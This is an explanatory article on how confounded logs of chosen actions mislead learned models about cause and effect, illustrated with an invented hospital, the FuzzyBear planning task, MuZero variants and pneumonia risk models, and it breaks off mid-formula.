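# How biased choice of actions in training data misleads models about cause and effect

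## Why a log of chosen actions can misstate their effects

Many machine-learning systems learn the effects of actions from records of past decisions, such as hospital charts of treatments and recoveries, search-engine logs of advertisements and clicks, or recordings of an operator steering a robot arm. Engineers train a model on such a log to predict an outcome from a situation and an action, then use its predictions to choose actions. But the actions in the log usually weren't chosen at random. A doctor prescribes a drug for a reason, and that reason is often related to how the patient would have fared without it. A model fitted to the log can therefore attribute to the drug a difference in outcomes that was due to which patients received it, and the mistake can stay hidden until someone prescribes the drug by a different rule.

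Medical researchers call this confounding by indication. *Pharmacoepidemiology unpacked*, a guide for junior researchers, describes it as the case where the reason for prescribing a drug, such as disease severity, is associated with the outcome. In machine learning, *Reliable Decision Support using Counterfactual Models* (Schulam and Saria, 2017) traces the same problem to how predictors are trained. An ordinary supervised model learns patterns that depend on the policy that chose the actions in its training data, and those patterns do not carry over when the policy changes. The *logging policy* (many papers say "behaviour policy") is the rule, person or agent that chose those actions. The *context* is everything that was true of the situation when the action was chosen, whether or not anyone recorded it.

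### An invented hospital

In this made-up example, a hospital sees 1,000 patients with the same diagnosis, 500 mild and 500 severe. Without treatment, 80% of the mild patients and 30% of the severe ones recover. Treatment raises the recovery rate by ten percentage points in both groups, so its true average effect is +0.10 for any mix of the two. The doctors can see who is badly ill, and they treat 90% of the severe patients and only 10% of the mild ones.

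| Severity | Action | Patients | Recovered | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | Treated | 50 | 45 | 0.90 |
| Mild | Untreated | 450 | 360 | 0.80 |
| Severe | Treated | 450 | 180 | 0.40 |
| Severe | Untreated | 50 | 15 | 0.30 |

Without the severity column, the log records only that 225 of 500 treated patients recovered (0.45) and 375 of 500 untreated patients recovered (0.75). Treatment therefore appears to lower the recovery rate by 0.30, when it actually raises it by 0.10.

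Nine-tenths of the treated group had severe cases, so only 35% of the group would have recovered without treatment, compared with 75% of the untreated group. That gap of −0.40 existed before anyone was treated. The treatment raised the treated group's recovery rate by 0.10, which narrowed the gap to the observed −0.30. The −0.40 is a *spurious correlation*, an association that reflects no effect of the action and that changes when someone chooses the actions differently.

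A model that takes only the treatment as input will learn exactly these two rates. More patients or a bigger network won't help, since 0.45 and 0.75 are the correct recovery rates for the patients the doctors chose to treat and those they didn't. Suppose a manager then uses the model to compare two new policies. For "treat everyone" it predicts a recovery rate of 0.45, but the true rate is 0.65 (half of 0.90 plus half of 0.40). For "treat no one" it predicts 0.75, but the true rate is 0.55. The manager stops the treatment, expecting 75% of patients to recover, but only 55% do, which is worse than the 60% the doctors achieved by their own judgement. The *regret*, meaning how much worse the chosen action is than the best one available, is 0.10.

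### Seeing an action and setting it

The notation for this difference comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The ordinary conditional probability p(y | a) is the chance of outcome y among the cases where somebody happened to take action a. The *interventional probability* p(y | do(a)) is the chance of y if someone sets the action to a from outside, whatever the context. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference with an espresso machine. The gauge reading closely tracks the pressure in the boiler, but forcing the needle to zero leaves the pressure unchanged. *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of sailors and scurvy. Conditioning on fruit means looking only at the sailors who ate it, while do(fruit) means making the whole crew eat it.

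Write x for what the model takes as input, a for the action, y for the outcome and u for the part of the context that the model does not take as input. Then the two quantities are:

p(y | x, a) = Σ_u p(u | x, a) · p(y | x, a, u)

p(y | x, do(a)) = Σ_u p(u | x) · p(y | x, a, u)

da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, set the same pair of sums side by side for expected rewards. The last factor, how patients of a given severity respond to a given action, is identical in both lines. Only the weights differ. In the hospital, x is the shared diagnosis and u is severity. Among treated patients the weights are 0.1 mild and 0.9 severe, and 0.1 × 0.90 + 0.9 × 0.40 = 0.45. In the whole population they are 0.5 and 0.5, which gives 0.65. For untreated patients the first line gives 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.75, and the second gives 0.55.

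Severity is a *confounder* here because it influenced both the doctors' choice and the outcome, and the model does not take it as input. (Kaddour and colleagues also use the term for variables the analyst observes.) The two lines agree whenever p(u | x, a) = p(u | x), meaning that once x is known, the doctor's action gives no further information about u. A hidden variable can meet this condition even if it affects the outcome. For example, a gene might hurt recovery but be invisible to the doctors and unrelated to anything they can see. It would make outcomes harder to predict, but it would not be a confounder, because treated and untreated patients would carry it equally often. *WhatIf* (Yang, Sun and Zhao, 2026) makes the same point about robots. A world model (a learned model that predicts what follows from a state and an action) is not misled about cause and effect just because an object's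 mass and friction are hidden from it. It is misled when whoever chose the logged actions used information about the outcome that the model lacks.

### Three ways to 0.65 and 0.55

The most dependable fix is to choose actions at random. If the hospital tosses a coin for each patient, the treated half contains 250 mild and 250 severe patients, of whom 225 and 100 recover, or 325 out of 500 (0.65). In the untreated half, 200 and 75 recover, or 275 out of 500 (0.55). This works even if nobody recorded severity or thought of it. In *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012) prefer experiments because a random choice is independent of every confounder, known or unknown. They also list drawbacks from their work on the advertising system of the search engine Bing. An experiment there required a full implementation of the proposed change and typically took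 a couple of months, and they thought it was probably impossible to randomise users and advertisers at the same time.

*Adjustment* requires the severity column but no experiment. For each action, the analyst takes the recovery rate at each severity from the table and averages these rates, weighting each by that severity's share of the whole population, as in the second of the two formulas. The result is 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.65 for treatment and 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.55 for no treatment.

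*Reweighting* reaches the same result using the *propensity*, the probability that the logging policy takes a given action in a given context. A treated mild patient had a propensity of 0.1 and so counts as ten patients, while a treated severe patient counts as 1/0.9. The weighted recoveries are 45 × 10 + 180/0.9 = 650 among the treated, out of a weighted total of 1,000, and 360/0.9 + 15 × 10 = 550 among the untreated. For any target policy, the weight is the probability that the policy would take the logged action in that context, divided by the propensity. Applying the same weights in a training loss lets a model learn from the log as if another policy had produced it.

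Unlike adjustment, reweighting doesn't require the analyst to see the context the system used to choose actions, as long as the system recorded its probability of choosing each one.

Bottou and colleagues give a real example, reprinting the counts from a 1986 comparison of two kidney-stone treatments with 350 patients each. Open surgery succeeded in 78% of cases and a less invasive puncture procedure in 83%. But doctors had preferred the puncture for small stones, which are easier to cure. Surgery did better for both small stones (93% against 87%) and large ones (73% against 69%). Weighting each treatment's two rates by the numbers of small and large stones among all 700 patients (357 and 343) gives about 83% for surgery and 78% for the puncture, almost exactly the reverse of the raw figures. These adjusted figures are the true interventional rates if stone size is the only confounder, but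 Bottou and colleagues warn that the real problem comes from confounders nobody knows about.

*Imitation-Regularized Offline Learning* (2019) uses the kidney-stone data to test reweighting. Its simulation treats the choice of operation as partly random, logs the probabilities and hides the stone size. A standard learning method scored 78.0 on the original log, close to the adjusted success rate of the puncture, and 83.3 on the reweighted log, close to that of surgery.

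### A missing variable and missing variation

Papers often use "confounding" or "causal confusion" for any failure of this kind, but the terms can cover three different problems. The log may record the context in which actions were chosen, but the model ignores it. The log may omit that context. Or the model may use the context, but the log has very few examples of some actions in it.

The hospital data without its severity column is an example of context that was recorded but left out of the model. This can happen, for example, because the column sits in another database or because a designer wanted a smaller input. The omission causes confounding, which the designer can fix by putting the column back or adjusting for it.

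If the doctors judged severity by eye and never wrote it down, nobody can add it to the log afterwards. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (Liao, Ren and Yang, 2026) gives a driving example, in which road or weather conditions absent from the log affect both the driver's braking and the chance of an accident. Kaddour and colleagues call a causal quantity identifiable if it can be computed from purely statistical quantities. When it is not identifiable, no amount of data of the same sort can isolate it. One can randomise future actions, look for logged propensities, or settle for bounds on the effect.

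In practice, charts are imperfect, so context may be only partly recorded. Suppose the hospital does record severity, but the chart is right for only 80% of patients in each group, while the doctors act on what they see at the bedside. Adjusting for the charted severity gives recovery rates of about 0.48 for "treat everyone" and 0.72 for "treat no one". The apparent effect moves only from −0.30 to −0.23, even though the chart is mostly right and an analyst could truthfully report having "controlled for severity". *When do confounding by indication and inadequate risk adjustment bias critical care studies?* (Sjoding, Luo and colleagues, 2015) uses simulations to study this risk in intensive care, where sicker patients get different treatments and incomplete adjustment can make a treatment look useless or harmful.

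A log can also mislead a model when treatment doesn't vary among patients of the same severity. Suppose the chart is perfect and the model uses it, but the hospital strictly treats every severe patient and no mild patient. The log then shows only that treated severe patients recover at a rate of 0.40 and untreated mild patients at 0.80. A simple model with one coefficient for severity and one for treatment has to divide this gap of 0.40 between them. The true coefficients are −0.50 for severity and +0.10 for treatment, but −0.40 and 0 fit the log equally well, as do 0 and −0.40. If every patient were treated, the three fits would predict recovery rates of 0.65, 0.60 and 0.40, respectively. Which fit a trained model ends up near depends on its architecture and training procedure.

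In the strict hospital, severity is recorded, and once it is fixed, the doctors' choice depends on nothing else that matters for recovery. The conditional distribution p(y | severity, a) therefore equals the interventional distribution p(y | severity, do(a)) for every combination that the log contains. But the log contains no treated mild patients, so neither distribution can be estimated for them. The problem is poor *overlap*, not confounding in the strict sense. Overlap, also called support, coverage or positivity, means that the logging policy took every action of interest often enough in every relevant context. Yang and colleagues prove that the two distributions are equal for supported pairs of history and action, assuming among other things that the recorded history contains everything the logging policy used. They add that a policy with no randomness provides no evidence about the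 alternatives, even when the equality holds. Liao and colleagues also list unmeasured confounding and insufficient coverage as separate challenges, and note that errors grow when an optimiser favours actions the data barely support.

Overlap can also be present but thin. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A tutorial for propensity score weighting methods*, distinguish structural violations, where the groups differ systematically as in the strict hospital, from violations that occur by chance in a finite sample. Suppose doctors treat one in a thousand mild patients. A log of 1,000 patients, half of them mild, will contain on average half a treated mild patient. A log of 100,000 will contain about fifty, each with a weight of 1,000, so a single recovery among them moves the estimate for "treat everyone" by a full percentage point. More data helps, but slowly. For structural violations, Liu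 and colleagues describe ways to narrow the question, such as dropping patients whose propensity is too near 0 or 1 and estimating the effect for the rest. This is legitimate, but the estimate then applies to fewer people, and in the strict hospital no patients would remain.

The two faults can occur together, and Liu and colleagues point out that positivity may fail whether or not the analyst has measured all the confounders. But the faults need different remedies. Adding a thousand treated patients to a log that omits the doctors' reasons does not make up for the omission, and recording another variable does not help if the action never varied.

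### Why the test set looks fine

The usual safeguard in machine learning is to train the model on part of the data and score it on the rest. The score can look excellent even with any of these faults.

The model that ignores severity predicted recovery rates of 0.45 for treated patients and 0.75 for untreated ones. The same doctors chose treatments for the held-out patients, so 45% of the treated patients and 75% of the untreated ones recovered. The model is therefore perfectly calibrated, and it will remain so on every further batch from the same hospital until somebody uses its predictions to choose treatments.

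If nobody recorded severity, no analysis of the log alone can show whether the drug helps. Suppose doctors at a second hospital decide each patient's treatment by coin toss, and the drug lowers the recovery rate from 0.75 to 0.45. The second hospital's log of treatments and outcomes is statistically identical to the first's, so no test on those two columns can tell the hospitals apart, even though the first should give the drug and the second should withhold it. More generally, *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) cites a proof by Bareinboim and colleagues that, for almost all causal models, observational data do not fully determine interventional quantities.

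When the log does contain severity, a second model that uses it will beat the first on held-out data. This is useful but weak evidence that leaving severity out distorted the first model's estimate of the treatment's effect. Severity predicts recovery, so including it would improve the score even if the doctors had assigned treatment by coin toss and leaving it out had distorted nothing. Held-out data also does little to expose thin overlap. The test set lacks treated mild patients for the same reason the training set does, so wild predictions about them barely affect the score. Liu and colleagues recommend checking overlap by plotting the estimated propensities for each group, and in a small table one can count the patients instead, but no comparable plot exists for a confounder that nobody recorded.

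Training only on untreated patients to predict how people fare without treatment doesn't solve the problem, as Schulam and Saria explain. In the invented hospital, nine in ten untreated patients are mild cases, so the estimate is again 0.75, while the true value for the whole population is 0.55.

Schulam and Saria also tested how much a model's predictions depend on the treatment policy behind its training data, which cannot be measured from a single log. They simulated patients under different policies, trained the same kind of model on each set, and compared the predictions on one common group of test patients. When only the policy changed, an ordinary model's risk scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, changed by 0.083 on average. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a patient at risk above one who is not, was 0.853 under one policy and 0.832 under the other. They also trained a model of the same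 form to predict what would happen without further treatment. Its scores changed by 0.001 and its AUC stayed at 0.872. But when they trained this second model on data from a policy that broke the method's assumptions, its scores changed by 0.128 and its AUC fell to 0.829. Statistical tests cannot check these assumptions, the main one being that doctors used no unrecorded information about the outcome when choosing treatments.

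A model can predict more accurately and still lead to worse decisions. Bottou and colleagues considered letting Bing's click model use the estimated click rate of a page's top advertisement when predicting clicks on the second. In their sample of 4,000 pages, people clicked the second advertisement more often when the top one had a high estimated click rate (7.5% against 6.2%), most likely because searches by people who want to buy something tend to have both strong top advertisements and more clicks on the second. When they split the pages by the model's existing estimate for the second advertisement, the relation reversed within each group. The new input would probably improve the predictions, but it would also lower the estimates for second advertisements on commercial pages. Some of those advertisements would then move to the less attractive sidebar, and Bottou and colleagues expected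 that this would probably lose clicks and money.

Even data collected after the change can mislead. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) studies medical models that predict an outcome without taking the treatment as an input. In its hypothetical case, a centre gives palliative radiotherapy only to the patients with the longest predicted survival, who have slow-growing tumours. Fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the centre withholds treatment from the patients it would have helped. They die sooner, as the model predicted, and the model then separates the two groups better than before. Good performance on historical data, including in external validation, therefore does not guarantee that a policy based on the model's predictions helps patients.

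### What would have happened to this patient

The probabilities above describe what happens if we do a, for a population or for a kind of patient. They don't tell us what would have happened in a particular case, such as whether a severe patient who recovered after treatment would have recovered without it. Kaddour and colleagues reserve the word *counterfactual* for this retrospective question, though other papers, including Schulam and Saria's, also use it for the interventional one. Even a perfect randomised trial does not settle the retrospective question. In the invented hospital, such a trial would show that 30% of severe patients recover untreated and 40% recover treated. The treatment could rescue 10% of patients and harm nobody, in which case three-quarters of those who recovered on it would have recovered anyway. It could also rescue 40% and prevent recovery in the 30% who would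 have recovered without it, in which case nobody who recovered on it would have recovered otherwise. The trial results would be the same in both cases, because nobody ever observes one patient both with and without the treatment. The textbook *Causal Inference* (2024) has a table of twenty Greek gods in which ten would die if all had heart transplants and ten would die if none did. The average effect is zero, yet the operation would kill six who would otherwise live and save six who would otherwise die. Yang and colleagues prove the corresponding result for world models, showing that two models can agree on the interventional probabilities of every action and still disagree about what switching actions would have done in a single case. The interventional probabilities are enough to choose the policy with the best average result, but working out how often a switch of treatment would hurt someone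 who was fine without it requires an assumption about the mechanism that neither the log nor the trial contains.

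## A planning model that omits what the policy saw: the FuzzyBear example

The hospital's model lacked severity because someone left a column out, but designers of planning systems often leave out far more on purpose. If a learned model predicted everything that an agent with a camera would observe, it would have to generate an image for every step of every candidate plan, which is slow and wastes computation on details that don't matter for the decision. Many systems therefore use models that neither take in nor generate all of the observations, which *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues, 2020) calls *partial models*. The simplest kind takes the starting situation and a sequence of actions and predicts a later reward.

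The agent that produced the training data did see the observations in between and chose its later actions in response to them. Those observations are therefore confounders for the partial model, even when the log contains all of them.

### Two bears

Rezende and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small decision task called FuzzyBear. An agent goes into a forest and meets a teddy bear or a grizzly with equal probability. It then hugs the bear or runs away. The reward is 1 for hugging a teddy, −0.5 for hugging a grizzly and 0 for running. In a variant called AvoidFuzzyBear, the agent can instead stay at home for a guaranteed reward of 0.6. Hugging teddies and running from grizzlies is the best strategy in the forest, but its average reward is only 0.5, so the agent should stay at home.

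Let s₀ be the start, a₀ the first action, s₁ the bear, a₁ the second action and r₂ the reward, and let π(a₁ | s₁) be the logging policy. A partial model trained to predict r₂ from s₀, a₀ and a₁ learns

p(r₂ | s₀, a₀, a₁) = Σ_s₁ [ p(s₁ | s₀, a₀) π(a₁ | s₁) / Σ_s₁′ p(s₁′ | s₀, a₀) π(a₁ | s₁′) ] · p(r₂ | s₁, a₁)

The expression in square brackets is each bear's share of the logged cases with that sequence of actions. It contains the logging policy π, so a different policy would produce a different prediction about the same forest.

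Suppose the logging policy hugs 90% of teddies and 10% of grizzlies. In 1,000 visits it hugs 450 teddies and 50 grizzlies, so nine in ten hugs go to a teddy, and the model predicts 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−0.5) = 0.85 for "visit and hug". The planner leaves home because 0.85 is more than the 0.6 it would get by staying, but an agent that decides at home to hug whatever it meets will average only 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = 0.25.

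If the agent then carries out its plan blindly, its regret is 0.35. Many agents plan again after each observation, which limits the damage. Once the agent sees the bear, it plans from that situation, so the model's predictions are correct again and the agent runs from grizzlies. Its average reward is then 0.5, for a regret of 0.1, but it makes the same mistake next time. Retraining on its new experience makes the prediction worse, because an agent that hugs only teddies produces a log in which every hug had a reward of 1.

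### A correct prediction that is still not enough

The interventional prediction drops π:

p(r₂ | s₀, do(a₀), do(a₁)) = Σ_s₁ p(s₁ | s₀, a₀) · p(r₂ | s₁, a₁)

The model now gives each of the two bears its true probability of one half, so it predicts 0.25 for "visit and hug" and 0 for "visit and run". Both predictions are correct regardless of the logging policy, and a planner that uses them makes the right choice, which is to stay at home.

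But it undervalues the forest. It rates a visit at 0.25, the better of the two sequences, when an agent that looks at the bear before acting can average 0.5. If staying at home gave a reward of 0.4, this planner would stay there and get 0.1 less than it could in the forest. This happens because do(hug) means hugging regardless of the bear, so no fixed sequence of such actions can express "hug if it's a teddy". Engineers call a fixed sequence an *open-loop* plan, and a plan whose later actions depend on later observations *closed-loop*. To evaluate closed-loop plans, Rezende and colleagues intervene on the policy, which means they replace the agent's rule for choosing actions and ask what would follow.

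One could also collect the log with a policy that ignores the bear. Then π cancels out of the first formula, and an ordinary partial model learns the interventional prediction. Rezende and colleagues reject this approach for complex environments because an agent that acts blindly would need an enormous amount of data to reach interesting states. The approach would also limit the planner to open-loop plans.

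### Recording what the agent meant to do

The repair works because engineers build the agent and can record any quantity it computes between observing and acting, an advantage hospital analysts rarely have. They choose one such quantity, z, so that what the agent knows can affect its action only through z. The agent first draws z from a distribution m(z | s), where s is its internal state, and then draws the action from π(a | z). Given z, the action carries no further information about the bear, so z can take the place of severity in the adjustment formula. In causal terminology, z is a *backdoor* variable.

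One convenient choice is the *intended action*. Agents in training commonly replace a small share of their actions, ε, with random ones in order to explore, and z can be the action the agent selected before this replacement. Suppose the agent always intends to hug teddies and run from grizzlies, and ε is 0.2. It then hugs 90% of teddies and 10% of grizzlies, as before, and 1,000 visits look like this:

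| Intended action (z) | Executed action | Visits | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hug | Hug | 450 | 1 |
| Hug | Run | 50 | 0 |
| Run | Hug | 50 | −0.5 |
| Run | Run | 450 | 0 |

From this table, the model learns to predict z given the start and the first action, and here it gives "hug" and "run" a probability of one half each. It also learns to predict the reward given the start, both actions and z. To evaluate a visit, the planner has the model generate z and picks the best action for each value. It hugs when z is "hug", for a reward of 1, and runs when z is "run", for a reward of 0. The average is 0.5, which is less than the 0.6 for staying at home, so the agent stays at home. The planner can also evaluate hugging regardless of z, and gets 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = 0.25. Both values are correct, even though the model never generates the bear.

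In general, let h stand for the model's summary of the start and of the simulated steps so far, and let ψ be the new rule for choosing actions. The prediction for an outcome y is then

p(y | h, do(ψ)) = Σ_z p(z | h) Σ_a ψ(a | h, z) · p(y | h, z, a)

Reweighting the log would also be valid, as Rezende and colleagues point out, but it would require refitting the model for every new ψ.

The repair still requires overlap, meaning that every action has a positive probability under every value of z. If the agent always did what it intended, the two middle rows of the table would be empty, so Rezende and colleagues require enough exploration to ensure overlap.

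The planner is also limited to the information in z. Suppose the 90% and 10% described the agent's intentions, with only a trace of exploration added. Hugging would then earn an average of 0.85 when z is "hug" and −0.35 when z is "run", so the best plan would be to follow the intention, for an overall average of 0.425. The logged agent earned the same amount, which is less than 0.5 because the intention is now an imperfect sign of which bear is there. *Causally Correct Partial Models*, a set of online reading notes on the paper, states the general restriction that the planner can change how actions depend on z but has to take m, the link from the agent's state to z, as given. Evaluating a policy that uses other features requires collecting new data with that policy and retraining the model.

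### What to use as z

A larger z lets the planner consider more policies but is harder to predict.

| Choice of z | What it offers | What it costs | Where the paper uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's whole internal state | Most information about the future | Expensive to generate at every step; irrelevant detail makes simulations noisier | Discussed only |
| Probabilities the policy gives to each action | Compact; separates situations that the policy treats differently | A continuous quantity, so the model needs a more elaborate distribution for it | 3D maze |
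| Intended action | Few possible values, so easy to predict and to search over | Says only which action the agent preferred | Bear tasks, MiniPacman |
| Cluster number summarising the probabilities or the observation | The designer sets the number of values | Can leave some confounding if the summary loses information | AvoidFuzzyBear |

The action probabilities in the second row are the propensities of the hospital example.

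### From exact calculations to a 3D maze

For the bear tasks, Rezende and colleagues first computed what each model would learn from unlimited data, which removes fitting error from the comparison. They used an agent that always intended the right action, and varied ε, the fraction of its actions chosen at random, from 0 to 1. The partial model predicted a value of about 1 for the forest when exploration was rare, twice what any policy can earn, and the value fell to 0.25 only when all actions were random. With the rewards above, it predicts 1 − 0.75ε, so more than 53% of the agent's actions would have to be random before the planner stayed at home. The model with z predicted the same value at every level of exploration.

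The experiments also used 500 randomly generated logging policies. The better the policy, the more the partial model overrated the forest, while with bad policies it was too pessimistic. For example, if an agent hugs only grizzlies, the partial model learns that hugging gives a reward of −0.5, so the best plan it can offer is to run, for a reward of 0. The model with z can plan to do the opposite of what the agent intended, for a reward of 0.5. In AvoidFuzzyBear, the model with z rated staying at home highest under all 500 policies.

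Trained neural networks behaved the same way. In one test the log came from an agent that visited the forest half the time and acted correctly there with probability 0.9, as in the worked example. A new policy then learned entirely from experience simulated by the model. Across 50 runs, the policy trained inside the partial model earned less than 0.6 while the model predicted more than 0.6. With the intended action as z, the policy earned 0.6, as the model predicted. In another test the agent planned by expectimax, a search that takes the best option at each decision and the average at each chance event. Only the partial model without z failed, once the search was deep enough to include the second action.

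Experiments in MiniPacman, a small two-dimensional maze game with randomly moving ghosts, tested whether the problem arises outside tasks built to show it. All the models were trained on data from the same pretrained policy, so differences in exploration could not explain the result. The partial model earned visibly less reward than the model with z, both with expectimax and with Monte Carlo tree search, which concentrates on the more promising branches. With z, tree search found a much better policy than the one that had produced the data. This is good evidence that the missing variable matters in an ordinary game, though the model with z has another advantage there because it can also represent plans that react to events.

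The 3D experiment tested only the models' predictions. An agent walked through a T-shaped maze in which food appeared at random on the left or the right, and z was the vector of the agent's action probabilities. After three frames that did not reveal where the food was, each model generated the rest of the episode from a given series of actions. The partial model generated the agent finding food too often, because the agent in its training data had usually turned towards the food. The model with z did so about half the time, which is the right rate for a turn chosen without seeing the food. When the researchers also supplied the real agent's z, food appeared consistently, so z carried the information about the food's location.

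They took these measurements after 15 to 20 million frames, when the agent had mastered the maze but still varied its actions. Later in training, the policy became nearly deterministic, and the model with z also became overoptimistic. It still had its backdoor variable, but the actions varied too little for it to learn from. Rezende and colleagues say that continued random exploration avoids this.

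### Which planning models are exposed

This problem arises only when the model omits observations, the environment is random or partly hidden, and the planner considers policies other than the one that produced the log. In a deterministic environment, the starting state and the actions already determine what the agent will see, so omitting the observations loses no information. A model that omits observations is also correct when it simulates the logging policy, but planners are usually used to find a better one.

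Models that generate each observation and feed it back in before the next step avoid this bias, provided the recorded observations include everything the policy used. They can evaluate any policy, but they are slow and their simulations are noisy. The equality that Yang and colleagues prove does not cover a partial model's second step, because by then the recorded history includes the bear, which the model does not receive as input.

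Rezende and colleagues cite MuZero, a DeepMind system that reached superhuman strength at Go, chess and shogi, as a notable partial model. It predicts rewards and values from a state and a series of actions without generating the observations between them. MuZero did surprisingly well on their random tasks, which they traced to how it searches. The value it learns for the first action alone ("visit the forest") is correct, because nothing confounds that step. The search averages this value with the biased ones further down the tree, and the correct value loses its influence only after many simulations. The search also favours actions that the agent's policy already prefers, which can keep the agent out of the forest.

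### Later planners that branch on events

A planner of this kind should get worse as it searches more, and *Vector Quantized Models for Planning* (Ozair, Li et al., 2021) reports this result in chess. MuZero was trained on about 3.5 million recorded games. One version modelled both players' moves, and the other was given only one player's moves and treated the opponent as part of the environment. The second version played considerably worse against the chess program Stockfish, and more search made it weaker still. Confounding probably contributed. People capture a queen when the opponent has left it undefended, so a model that isn't given the opponent's replies can treat the opponent's blunder as a result of the plan to capture the queen. But the experiment does not isolate this cause, since even unbiased predictions for a fixed series of moves would be a poor guide to playing an opponent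 who responds to each move.

To fix this, they trained a network that compresses whatever is new in each observation into a discrete code, and let the search branch over codes as well as moves. One can compute these codes afterwards from an existing log, whereas Rezende and colleagues' z has to be recorded while the agent is acting. The new planner matched the version of MuZero that saw both players' moves, but only when the search assumed the worst code for the player. It did less well when the search averaged over the codes. As with the cluster numbers in the table above, anything the code discards can still confound the model if the logging policy used it.

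DeepMind built a similar idea into MuZero itself. *Planning in Stochastic Environments with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, 2022) describes Stochastic MuZero, which splits each step into the effect of the action and a chance event, such as a dice roll. An encoder learns the chance events from later observations. The model learned 21 outcomes in backgammon, the number of distinct rolls of two dice, and a single outcome in Go, where nothing is random. It matched MuZero at Go and strongly outperformed it at the puzzle game 2048. Schrittwieser presents this as a way to handle randomness, but it also puts the event the agent responded to back into the model's input.

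Such changes do not fix poor overlap. In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues trained MuZero agents on two control tasks and the Atari game Breakout. All three were deterministic and fully observable, which rules out confounding by skipped observations. The model's predictions still became less accurate as the evaluated policy diverged from the one that had collected the data. MuZero's search favours actions that its policy already makes likely, which helped here too because the model was more accurate for those actions.

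The bear problem has since turned up in systems that don't plan with a world model. Some robot-learning methods train a *critic*, a network that estimates the long-run reward of taking a series of actions, or chunk, from a given state. *Decoupled Q-Chunking* (Li, Park and Levine, 2025) shows that such a critic is unbiased if the chunk was chosen independently of the states that came up while it ran, and otherwise does not distinguish a lucky success from a reliable one. The paper measures the discrepancy as the distance between the states that followed a chunk in the log and those that would follow if someone replayed it blindly. For "visit and hug" this distance is 0.4, since 90% of the logged hugs involved a teddy and a blind replay would meet one 50% of the time. If the distance is at most ε for every chunk in the log, and the log covers the best behaviour, the learned policy falls short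 of the optimum by at most 3ε / ((1 − γ)(1 − γʰ)), where γ is the discount on future rewards and h is the length of the chunk. A small average distance does not guarantee this, because a learner that picks the highest-scoring chunk will favour the rare chunk that succeeded by luck.

Their method scores long chunks of actions, but the policy commits to only the first few before observing again. In AvoidFuzzyBear, an agent that committed to one action at a time would still leave home, because the critic would rate "visit and hug" at 0.85. But the agent would see the bear before deciding whether to hug it, which would cut the regret from 0.35 to 0.1.

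## Reasons for acting that were never recorded: pneumonia records and confounded Atari games

The fix in the bear tasks depended on recording what the agent intended before it acted. Hospital records seldom include this information. They list what the doctors did and what happened to the patient, but leave out much of the doctors' reasoning.

In the mid-1990s, a project involving several institutions tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the results. Neural networks gave the most accurate predictions, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. A less accurate program that learned readable rules produced the strange rule that patients with a history of asthma have a lower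 risk of dying from pneumonia.

Doctors regard asthma as a serious danger in pneumonia, but asthmatic patients did die less often than pneumonia patients in general. When the team asked the project's doctors about this at a meeting, they explained that hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked well enough to lower their death rate. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, presents this explanation as probable and adds that people with asthma probably pay more attention to their breathing and seek help sooner.

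The team never used the neural network on patients. If hospitals had used it to decide whom to admit, it would probably have given asthmatic patients low risk scores, and hospitals would have sent some of them home without the care that had made those scores low. According to Caruana and colleagues, asthmatic patients have a much higher risk than average without hospital treatment. It is unknown how many would have died. Testing did not reveal the danger, because the asthmatic patients in the test set had received the same intensive care.

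The team chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but anyone could see the negative weight and change it. They could have repaired the neural network for asthma too, but they worried about what else it might have learned, for instance that pregnancy lowers risk, if pregnant women also received more aggressive treatment. Their worry proved reasonable when Caruana and colleagues later trained a more transparent model on 14,199 patients from the project. This model adds up a readable curve for each feature, plus a few for pairs of features, and it reached an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. It again predicted lower risk for patients with asthma. It also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, two patterns nobody had noticed in the 1990s.

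The proposed repair is to delete the asthma curve or redraw it by hand. Deleting it gives an asthmatic patient the same predicted risk as a similar patient without asthma, which is still too low if asthma is dangerous. Redrawing it requires a number from outside the records. Someone must also recognise the pattern as wrong, which was easy for asthma but would be harder for a risk factor that doctors don't yet know about.

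The model's 46 inputs covered each patient's history, examination, laboratory tests and chest X-ray, but not the treatment that followed, so it learned how patients fare under current care. Caruana points out that this prediction is right for an insurer deciding how much money to set aside. It becomes wrong when a hospital uses it to change the care. Adding treatment as an input would have helped only partly. If hospitals admitted nearly every asthmatic patient, the records would contain little about what happens to those sent home, a problem called poor overlap. And if doctors chose intensive care partly on impressions they never wrote down, those impressions would still be confounders.

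*Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) describes how unrecorded reasons for treatment can mislead a model about vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure in septic shock. Guidelines call for adjusting the dose to keep blood pressure up. But doctors often stop the drugs because a patient has moved to comfort care, not because the patient has improved. Across studies, staff had withdrawn life support from anywhere between 0% and 84% of patients who died in intensive care. The records include the doses but not the goal of care, so a model trained on them may learn to withdraw the drugs from patients who are getting worse but could still be saved.

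### What the log can still establish

Another million records from the same hospitals would have the same gap. Even so, a log with an unrecorded confounder puts some limits on the effect of an action. Take an outcome Y between 0 and 1, and let p(a) be the share of patients who received action a. If everyone received a, nothing would change for the patients who received it anyway, and their average outcome is in the log. So

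E[Y | do(a)] = p(a) · E[Y | a] + (1 − p(a)) · m

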